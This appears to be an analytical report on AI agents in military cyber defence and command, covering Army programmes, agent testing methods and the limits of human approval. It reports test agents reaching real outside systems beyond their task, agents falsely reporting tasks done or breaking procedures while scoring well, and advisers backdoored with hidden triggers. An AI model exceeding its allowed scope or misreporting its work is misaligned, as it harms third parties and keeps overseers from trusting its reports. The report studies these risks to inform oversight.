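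An agent needs much more information before it attacks a computer abroad than before it isolates one of its own brigade's laptops. If it isolates a laptop by mistake, the brigade can usually reconnect it within minutes. But intruders often work through other people's computers, so the computer abroad could belong to a clinic. The clinic would have no telephone number for the brigade and might not know why its computer failed. If the agent deleted data that the clinic had not backed up, nobody could recover it, as happened to some victims of NotPetya.

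Flagging also carries risk. An agent that raises hundreds of false alarms can cause analysts to overlook the real one. Giving an agent authority to isolate systems will not help if the agent misses the intruder.

### The US Army's defensive agents

The US Army already runs agents in its live networks but says that people are still responsible for the risks. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks opponents' systems, set up a small unit called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build the agents. By August, 17 teams of agents were searching the Department of Defense's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The article quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, as saying, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf."

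By October the task force had mapped out agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit normally made up of human specialists. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents practise in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from the real network, and that people check and retrain them before letting them work in the Army's network. Eubank said that none "have strayed to this point" and that the command plans to reduce the restrictions step by step.

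Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reported that Eubank also described all of the work as "human-in-the-loop". The phrase may mean something looser here than human approval of each action, because every team of agents checked in with its human team daily and an agent could take thousands of steps between check-ins. That would matter much more for an agent that changes settings than for one that only searches logs. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks agents may eventually do unsupervised, so its decisions would be better evidence than the label of how much authority the agents have.

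The largest benefit Eubank reported was that an agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If the work was analysis, as the job title suggests, the command could save the same amount of time with an agent that only advises. Eubank gave no details of how the command compared the agent with the officer, or how many errors each made.

#### The April exercise

The Army's interest in more independent agents grew out of a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Executives from 14 technology companies discussed a future Indo-Pacific crisis in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Army hoped to start trials of promising products within 30 to 90 days.

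Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the exercise was a seminar in which each executive offered suggestions and officers asked questions. That format could not test whether agents would defend a network well. The scenario's premise was also that people were too slow, so the exercise is not evidence that they are. Several of the companies sell automated defences, so their advice warrants some caution.

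The exercise changed what the Army was asking for. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, said the service was already very good at using AI to detect attacks and now wanted agents that respond to them. He also asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a war than in peacetime. Eubank's staff began working on a "risk acceptance continuum" to answer that question. In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, Eubank said that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

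#### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to build such a response. Its agents will read data from the Army's many network sensors and carry out defensive actions through the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). The Army chose Amazon Web Services, which had taken part in the April exercise, and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions. Their pilot contracts total $2.6 million, according to Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

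The requirements in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* show how easily a system that advises could become one that acts. IRON will work through security tools such as the Microsoft Defender antivirus program, and its seven functions range from placing temporary firewall blocks to repairing software flaws. Administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before it makes a given level of response. They also need a switch that stops pending actions within seconds, a function that reverses commands, and a complete record of actions. Pugh expects the agents to respond together with a human operator at first and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously", a change that administrators could make by adjusting the confidence thresholds.

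These controls are sensible, but they deal with the agent's own mistakes better than with an enemy's interference. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's products for cyber defence, warned that if attackers take over the agents, "now we're exposed". An agent that can isolate any computer would be valuable to capture, because whoever controlled it could disconnect the headquarters without breaking into anything else. The intruder might also be able to alter the record or disable the stop switch, unless both are on a system the agent can't reach.

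### ECHOTRIBBLE and agents that attack

Army Cyber Command also wants agents that attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents The Intercept obtained about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. They describe agents that move through computer systems by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". According to a document answering contractors' questions, the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralizing can mean disabling a threat temporarily or completely, or "deleting the threat from the target".

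A mistaken temporary shutdown would be far easier to repair than a mistaken deletion. "Deleting the threat" could mean either removing a hostile program from a computer or erasing an opponent's own software. A commander who approves "neutralizing" a target without specifying the method would leave that choice to the agent.

Public records support part of this account. According to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the organisers state on their website that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent inside such a system may be unable to ask for approval or receive an order to stop, so its commander would have to make every decision before it went in. The same is true of a missile launched without a radio link, but the missile can hit only one place. In one example in the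 Army's slides, the software copies itself to other devices on the same network. Whoever releases it would need to set limits in advance on where copies may go and what they may damage, as Stuxnet's creators tried to do.

ECHOTRIBBLE is still at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the Army picked one on 8 October 2026 without naming the winner. In the slides, the prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic, because the Army still had to write a contract in October. Eubank's statement that all current work has a human in the loop is compatible with ECHOTRIBBLE, because the command doesn't have it yet.

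David Krueger, a machine learning professor whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told The Intercept that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous". Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing unintended damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). The command may have safeguards it keeps secret, and much would depend on them because the published requirements include little human oversight.

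### What current models can do in a network

AI models can now break into a small, weakly defended company network without human help, at least in simulation. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, gave models a 32-step attack on a simulated network of this kind, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

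The AI Security Institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

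| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's definition of that rating includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

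The test was easier than an attack on a military network would be. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A defender might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off. The test also covered only attack, so we can't infer from it how well the same models would protect a network or tell a hostile computer from a harmless one.

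An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert team time to respond if somebody notices the intruder in the first few, which complicates the claim that attacks are too fast for people. The low price may be the bigger problem. At $168 per run, an attacker could pay for 1,000 attempts with $168,000, and a team that can handle one intrusion in 15 hours could not handle 1,000. As with a long target list, more staff and fewer weak points in the network would help.

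### When agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computer systems outside the tests. Both companies had reduced or removed the models' usual safeguards to measure their capabilities. The incidents are evidence of how far an agent can go beyond its assigned task and how long people can take to find out, but they don't show how often a military agent would go wrong.

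The incidents varied widely in scope. OpenAI's models compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend. If those events were spread evenly over 48 hours, there were about six a minute, and an analyst who stopped to think for 20 minutes would have fallen about 120 events behind. Anthropic's models affected three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. In one of those cases, the model's work reached 15 real systems within about an hour.

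Confusion about what was real explains much of what happened in the Anthropic cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the connection was live. One model searched for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. A military agent could make a similar mistake in an opponent's network, where a ministry and a hospital might share a supplier or use similar names for their computers. One of Anthropic's models identified an account it had reached as unrelated to the exercise and stopped, but by then it had already compromised a company's application.

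OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to a false belief. The company said its models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution to their test. Telling an agent more accurately where it is would help correct a false belief, but might do nothing to prevent this behavior. A commander would also need to restrict which systems the agent can reach, whatever it believes about them.

Detection took a long time even though both companies specialise in AI. The earliest Anthropic incidents happened in April, but the company found them only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, discovered its intrusion and announced it before anyone had identified the models responsible. An army that sends an agent into foreign networks therefore shouldn't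 rely on complaints from the owners of computers the agent enters by mistake, and needs its own record of where the agent went.

### What waiting for approval costs

An intruder keeps working while an analyst decides what to do, so an approval step in cyber defence gives the intruder more time. Britain's defence ministry had concluded by early 2025 that it could not expand its human defences enough to match the volume and complexity of attacks. It was funding research towards "Full Auto" defence for ships, vehicles and similar equipment, according to the programme's newsletter, ARCD (2025). A ship at sea may have no specialist on board and no reliable link to one ashore.

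The threat has grown since then. In early November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still saying that attacks had not risen in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, it described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, had already warned in a blog post that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the victim's computer, while the defender needs that computer to keep working.

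The rule for deciding whether to delay a strike becomes simpler here, because the analyst can still isolate the computer later. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, D the damage an intruder does during the wait, and F the cost of isolating a healthy computer. If the analyst would reject every false alarm, acting at once is cheaper when:

p × D > (1 − p) × F

Suppose a headquarters gets 100 alarms in a night and 20 are real. In each real case, the intruder takes over another computer every five minutes until somebody isolates the first one. Each extra computer takes eight hours of work to clean. An analyst needs 20 minutes to check an alarm, and in that time the intruder takes over four more computers. Waiting for the analyst therefore adds 32 hours of work per real alarm. If a laptop is wrongly isolated, its user loses one hour.

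| Situation | Isolate at once | Wait for the analyst | Act at once if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, fast intruder | 80 hours lost | 640 hours lost | 3% |
| Servers that cost 50 hours each if wrongly isolated | 4,000 hours lost | 640 hours lost | 61% |
| Laptops, intruder taking one computer every two hours | 80 hours lost | 27 hours lost | 43% |

For laptops facing a fast intruder, the expected harm from waiting is eight times that from acting, even though four out of five isolations would be mistakes. The same agent, with the same error rate, should wait when the computer is an important server. The last column shows the kind of confidence threshold that IRON's administrators will have to set, and the example suggests setting a separate one for each type of computer. The threshold works only if the agent's stated confidence is accurate. If it reports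 70% confidence for alarms that are real 20% of the time, it will isolate servers it should leave alone.

The example optimistically assumes that the analyst never approves a false alarm and starts on every alarm immediately. If ten alarms arrive together and one analyst takes them in turn, the last waits 200 minutes, by which time the intruder has taken 40 computers instead of 4. An analyst who caught only half of the false alarms would approve 40 wrong isolations. For servers, that would add 2,000 hours, although the total would still be lower than if the agent acted at once.

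An enemy could reverse the result for laptops by causing false alarms on purpose. If it found an easy way to make healthy laptops look infected, it could set off 2,000 alarms in a night. The agent would then disconnect most of the headquarters by itself. The loss would be far greater than 2,000 hours lost separately, because nobody could pass work to a colleague with a working laptop. A cap on isolations per hour would limit this, but it would leave some real intruders connected during a large attack.

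A headquarters can also gain time for approval by slowing the intruder down. The NCSC says that the recent attacks exploit no new weaknesses, and that AI mainly reduces the margin for error for organisations that neglect the basics. If prompt repairs and stricter access limits slow the intruder to one computer every two hours, the headquarters moves from the first row of the table to the third, where it can wait for a person to decide. These measures won't stop every attack, but they reduce how much authority the agent needs.

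The formula also applies to Pugh's question of whether agents should have more freedom in wartime. War probably raises D, since an intruder could disrupt operations as well as steal data. It also raises F, because a wrongly isolated server may be carrying orders to artillery or warnings to aircrew. If both double, the threshold does not change. The case for more freedom is stronger if alarms arrive faster than analysts can review them, because a longer queue raises D without changing F.

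## Testing an agent that acts, and what the tests can show

Confidence thresholds and access limits protect a headquarters only if an agent behaves in the field as it did in testing. Testers have more experience with advisory software, and their checks for it also apply to agents.

### What testers check in a system that advises

The CSET brief *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives commanders a framework for judging decision support systems that covers a system's scope, the data behind it, and how people use its output.

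Scope means the tasks a system should and should not do. A program that finds a sniper's blind spots in a picture has one narrow task, and testers can check its answers on the ground. Some companies have instead advertised an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, suggests plans and sends commands to a drone. Officers will probably use such a product for tasks that nobody has tested it on.

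A system can also fail when the context changes. Software that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Testers therefore need to try a system in several settings and tell users where it performs poorly.

Predictions about people warrant less trust than predictions about physical objects. Well-understood physical laws determine where a ballistic missile lands, and testers can check a prediction by firing a missile. An uprising depends on thoughts that nobody can observe directly, and there are at most a few hundred past cases to learn from. Even weather forecasts, which draw on known physics and plentiful data, are reliable only about a week ahead. Probasco and colleagues add that researchers have adequately validated few military models that go beyond physics.

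All of these checks apply to an agent too, but the framework leaves out physical control, such as steering a swarm of drones. An agent that acts can also do harm while reaching a correct result.

### Judging the whole trajectory

A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, tool uses and intermediate results by which an agent pursues a goal. Suppose an agent has to get fuel to a battalion by noon. The fuel arrives on time, but the agent took the only drone away from a bridge to scout the road and sent the route to an ally over an open channel. A tester who checks only whether the fuel arrived on time will record a success.

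Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, looked for such hidden faults in 424 recorded runs of customer service agents. In one run, a customer asked an agent to cancel duplicate flights. The agent cancelled the right ones and got a perfect score, but never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations had worked. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

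That figure overstates the danger, because the most common violation was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. But another model, o4-mini, seven times changed customers' accounts without the required identity check. These models are now old, and all the runs came from one benchmark. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a separate study of web agents, in which agents breached the safety policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

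Testers should judge the process and the outcome separately. Under the grading instructions in *CONTRA* (2026), "a lucky outcome does not redeem an unsafe process," and a bad outcome does not count against a sound process. This matters in war because an enemy can defeat a good plan. Testers also need to follow a task to its end. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of thirteen models, some unsafe outcomes appeared only after several safe steps.

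Reading thousands of trajectories is too much work for people, so Sharma and colleagues had a language model do it, which took about two minutes and cost about two cents per run. Richard and colleagues warn that such AI judges also need to be tested. In one experiment they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use AI judges to pick out runs for closer study, but not to certify a system.

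### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues examined whether established military testing can support confidence in agents. They screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices (distinct methods, measures or procedures), and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices depend on, which fall into four groups.

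| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It invents sequences of actions, and similar tasks can lead to very different ones |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses its sources while it works |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms stay the same | It can gain tools and helper agents after certification |
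| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without any declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It sets its own subgoals and reorders priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents send each other free-form messages that no tester supplied |
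| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to step in | It works fast, changes over time and delegates tasks |

These weaknesses make it harder to infer from a test how an agent will behave in the field. Suppose an agent handles 200 orders correctly in an exercise, and a headquarters concludes that it can safely reroute convoys in a war. Even if the test result is accurate and the standard reasonable, that conclusion holds only if the war resembles the exercise and the agent has not changed since. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. Unless it can justify applying test results to the field, it could formally keep that promise and still learn little about how the agents will behave in use.

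Richard and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They inferred the strain on the assumptions from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, not from empirical tests. They read only public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Many of the remedies they discuss come from other fields, and nobody has tried them in command work. The paper is therefore good evidence that the public case for confidence has gaps, but it doesn't show that any fielded system is unsafe.

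### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how an agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as their methods mature.

| Claim | What testers would have to show | One way to gather evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting | Draw test scenarios from the stated conditions |
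| Correct trajectories | They can recognise a bad plan even when the result looks fine | Check each tool use and the order of steps |
| Enforceable rules | Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Try to get forbidden requests past the checker |
| Detecting change | Real changes in behaviour stand out from ordinary variation | Repeat identical runs to measure the variation |
| Explaining change | They can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Alter one item in the agent's memory and compare runs |
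| Correcting errors | A correction reaches everything that relied on the error, in time | Trace which plans and summaries used it |
| Composition | Confidence in single agents also holds for the team | Test the whole team under different structures |
| Interfaces | They can observe what agents pass to each other | Distort messages and watch the receivers |
| Tracing failures | They can find where a team's error began and how it spread | Plant known errors at handovers |
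| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitor the team during tests and in service |

The list leaves out supervisability, which testers can assess only through experiments with people. They also need to know how reliably an agent performs before they can judge whether officers trust it too much.

The reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs, so a tester who has not measured that variation cannot tell whether a team works better than its members. Testing agents separately can miss dangers that appear when they work together. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% using either model alone.

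### Memory, new tools and variation between runs

An agent's memory can make it worse at a task it has already done correctly. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents schedule events in a calendar that listed participants under "attendees". The field's name then changed to "guests". In one run, the agent could see the new name in the tool's description but still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

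The team ran such tests with six models and several kinds of change. When the documentation left out what a number meant, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience still succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks, while those with no experience succeeded in at least 88%. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent reported the task as done.

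The same thing could happen at a headquarters that switches from a supply system where priority 1 is the most urgent to one where priority 4 is. An agent that remembered the old scale would mark an urgent ammunition request as priority 1, now the least urgent level, then report that it had filed the request. The agent's own software would be unchanged, so a rule requiring new tests after each declared change to the agent would not apply. Wiping its memory would prevent the error but also erase what it had learned that was still valid.

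Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them check the stored result after each request did help, but it more than doubled the number of model calls, which seems acceptable for an ammunition request. None of the six models is among the strongest now available, and stronger models may do better. But *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stored memories distorted tool use in every model it covered, which suggests that the problem is widespread.

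Adding tools to an agent allows behaviour that earlier tests could not have covered. An agent certified with six tools has 6^5, or 7,776, possible sequences of five tool uses. If a unit then adds two tools, the total rises to 8^5, or 32,768, and the original tests covered none of the 24,992 sequences that include a new tool. Most of those would be useless, but one might look up a unit's position with an old tool and send it to an outsider with a new one.

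An agent can also succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, so a stable average can hide unpredictable results in half the scenarios. On the 34 hard planning problems in *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent solved 11 at least once in three attempts but only one in all three.

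Variation between plans is less of a problem in an adviser, because a staff can ask for three plans and compare them. An agent that acts may carry out the first plan it produces, so testers need to know how bad its worst plans are as well as how good its plans are on average.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Testers can calculate how many error-free trials they need to support a low failure rate. If an agent fails on a share p of tasks, its chance of completing N independent trials without a failure is:

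(1 − p)^N

A common standard is to run enough trials that an agent with a given failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. For a failure rate of 1%, that takes 299 trials, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same figure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Average failures in 1,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100 |
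| 5% | 59 | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.1 |

Ten trials without a failure still leave open a failure rate of up to 25.9%, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026). A single failure makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence, a looser standard than the first paper's, takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

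Even a small failure rate makes a failure likely over many actions. An agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions. The truck-routing agent would take that many in 25 minutes.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and see no failures in 300 trials. If the trials were independent, the testers could rule out a failure rate above about 1%. But if the agent always did the same thing in the same scenario, they would have only 30 separate pieces of evidence and could rule out only rates above 9.5%. The correct limit is usually between these two figures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that wrongly assuming independence sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes a claim dangerously optimistic.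 Trials can also be dependent because the agent remembers earlier ones.

The trials must also resemble the work the agent will do. An exercise may contain few of the situations that cause failures, but an enemy will look for those situations and try to create more.

An agent's record under supervision is a poor substitute for such trials. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that approved actions provide evidence of how often the agent fails under review, but the operator needs to know how often it fails without review. Officers may have given the agent only easy tasks or corrected its drafts before sending them, so a record of 300 good orders that an officer checked first doesn't establish that the agent would have done as well alone.

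### Keeping evidence valid after fielding

A headquarters can make these problems easier to manage by giving an agent a bounded mission. Makers of self-driving cars state the roads, weather and speeds they designed a car for, and testers draw scenarios from those conditions. A brigade could likewise limit an agent to rerouting supply trucks behind the front, using four named tools. The limits are harder to set in war because an enemy can change the conditions on purpose.

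The brigade can also have a separate program check each consequential action against written rules before the action takes effect. One rule might block any order that moves a screening unit within two hours of an attack. The checker works the same way however the agent reached its decision, and testers can examine a short list of rules far more thoroughly than they can examine a language model. But the checker will miss dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, and no rule can fully express a commander's intent.

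Fielding an agent in stages produces evidence under real conditions before its mistakes can do much harm. At first, the agent might write orders that the software records but does not send, while officers send their own. This can reveal a bad first order, but it is weaker evidence about later orders, because the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier ones. A later stage could let the agent send a few orders that the staff can easily reverse.

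Test evidence should also expire. A certificate could lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the brigade replaces the model, adds a tool or moves to another theatre. Hegseth's demand for new commercial models within 30 days of their release could make certificates lapse often, so the brigade would need tests it can repeat quickly.

Memory can change an agent without any such event. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified agent and periodically running it on a sample of the fielded agent's real tasks. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 4 of 100 tasks, but the fielded agent disagrees with the copy on 20, memory has probably changed the fielded agent's behaviour. The change may be an improvement, as it was with valid experience in the calendar tests, so somebody still has to examine the 20 cases. The frozen copy also helps check automatic monitors, which can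 miss a slow decline if they keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour.

A purely advisory system also needs a bounded mission and evidence with an expiry date. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision support, and to be able to withdraw it. They call for assessments that are "frequent if not continuous". Staged fielding also helps with advisory systems, since officers can compare the advice with their own decisions before relying on it. A system that only advises doesn't need a checker, because it takes no actions that a checker could block, but an assistant that also steers drones does need one.

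## Judging whether acting adds risk or only moves it

Systems that advise and systems that act need many of the same safeguards, which raises the question of how much danger comes from acting itself. Some writers think letting software act mainly moves risk, because software that gathers and interprets the evidence makes the important choices before anyone approves a strike. Others think acting adds risk, or that it can lower risk by taking slow, tired or overloaded people out of the process.

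### Choices made before the signature

The argument that acting mainly moves risk rests on data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and people into one picture. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander who suspects that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks in plain language which one. Older software could help only if someone had decided beforehand what it should look for. An agent built on a language model could detect that three cameras had each recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and identify the most likely truck.

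Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, identifies four features that make such agents useful and also take choices away from people. The table shows how they apply to the search for the truck.

| Feature | What the agent might do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends a second drone when the first picture is poor | When the evidence is good enough, and when to consult a person |
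| Interpretation | Treats a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph as the same truck | What conflicting reports mean |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Breaks the search into smaller tasks and reorders them when a new vehicle appears | What the commander's order requires in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Recalls that tree shade once changed a vehicle's colour, and accepts a weaker match | Which past cases matter |

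Under the action test, this agent acts because it moves drones, even if it only advises the commander. It is unclear whether any armed force relies on such an agent yet. Davidovic discusses Anduril's Lattice, which combines sensor data and can assign tasks to drones and weapons, but notes that there is no public evidence that a language model runs it.

A fixed rule such as "ask an officer when confidence is below 80%" may not return these choices to people, because the language model might still have to interpret the rule. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by having ordinary software apply the rule, and Davidovic recommends keeping some parts of an agent outside the model's control. But the confidence figure would presumably still come from the model. Memory can also make an agent's choices harder to check. If the agent treats two trucks differently when they look the same to an officer,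 the officer can't easily tell whether it is using relevant stored information or has made a mistake.

Negotiators in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have drafted a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Davidovic argues that human judgment meets even a minimal standard only if it helps explain, in ordinary terms, why an outcome occurred. In an analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The officer's omission is the main explanation for the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Similarly, if a commander approved a strike using only the evidence an agent selected, the commander's signature would explain little about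 why that target was hit.

The analogy works well for missing evidence, but the person who left out the alibi was human. Commanders have always depended on what their staffs choose to show them, and the people who approved the Minab strike relied on an outdated database entry. Courts deal with this partly by giving the accused a lawyer who can look for the video. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* similarly argues that human oversight in warfare is plausible if people have independent inputs, but may be illusory if they see only what the machine sees.

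Explaining outcomes is also a poor way to judge an approver. If an approver stops 14 of 20 wrong strikes, the agent's data may explain each of the six that went ahead. Nobody asks for an explanation of the other 14, because nothing happened. The approver can therefore be absent from every explanation despite having prevented most of the wrong strikes.

Davidovic's argument is more useful as a warning about the catch rate. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors come from evidence the agent left out, and the other five are visible on the screen. An approver who sees only the screen might catch four of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, a catch rate of 20%. If a separate source exposes nine of the hidden errors, the rate rises to 65%. In this invented example, approval is a much stronger safeguard in the second case, although the agent and the approver are the same.

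### Three objections to Davidovic's argument

Critics could reply that people exercise judgment when they design and test an agent, and that participants in international talks already count some control exercised before deployment. Davidovic accepts that a person need not decide every step. But an agent that sets its own subgoals and changes its plans from memory may do things that neither its developer's nor its commander's intentions explain. This argument is convincing for an agent with a broad goal and many tools, but weaker for one that can only reroute supply trucks within a fixed area, since the intentions of the people who set those limits would explain much of what it did. Davidovic acknowledges that one of the most important questions in the debate is how far human judgment can be from an outcome and still count.

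People could also supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic replies that it would process too much data for anyone to follow, so supervisors would need other AI tools, which would also interpret the data. The supervisors would then judge whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether the hostage was in the truck. This seriously limits their ability to stop errors as they happen, but officers can still audit a random sample of finished cases without another agent. An audit comes too late to protect a wrongly chosen truck, but it can show that the system often chooses the wrong one.

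The most obvious objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic answers with the prosecutor analogy, so this reply also depends on the commander having no other way to discover what the agent left out.

Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic. Governments should therefore, in Davidovic's view, stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it can't work, because in those cases it is "window dressing" that distracts from better testing and firmer technical limits. Davidovic still expects human judgment to help in other cases, such as with software that recognises objects for one-way attack drones.

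### Whether advice is the neglected danger

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call decision support, in which AI only advises, a neglected source of military risk. They warn that an adviser could learn to favour unimportant targets because those are easy to confirm, or report too few expected civilian deaths because an accurate figure would complicate the mission. An enemy might also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misidentifies targets when a hidden trigger appears. Researchers have observed these kinds of failure in experiments, but that doesn't establish how common they are in targeting systems.

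Advice can also make the people who receive it worse at their jobs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who repeatedly defer to software may lose the ability to make difficult assessments. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes a similar concern, that commercial AI tools could weaken the US military's ability to tell fact from fiction. A headquarters might then measure a catch rate of 70% in its first month and have a much lower one a year later, even if the software hasn't changed.

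This is a good argument for regulating advisers, but it doesn't show that acting adds no risk. If an AI adviser understates the likely deaths, a military lawyer might count the houses in a photograph and object. If the same system could launch the strike itself, it could act on that error without anyone having to look at the photograph.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. Davidovic's argument suggests that these reviews could fail if every reviewer sees the same evidence, selected by the system. The recommendation would be stronger if at least one reviewer had to consult a source the system had not chosen.

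### What acting adds

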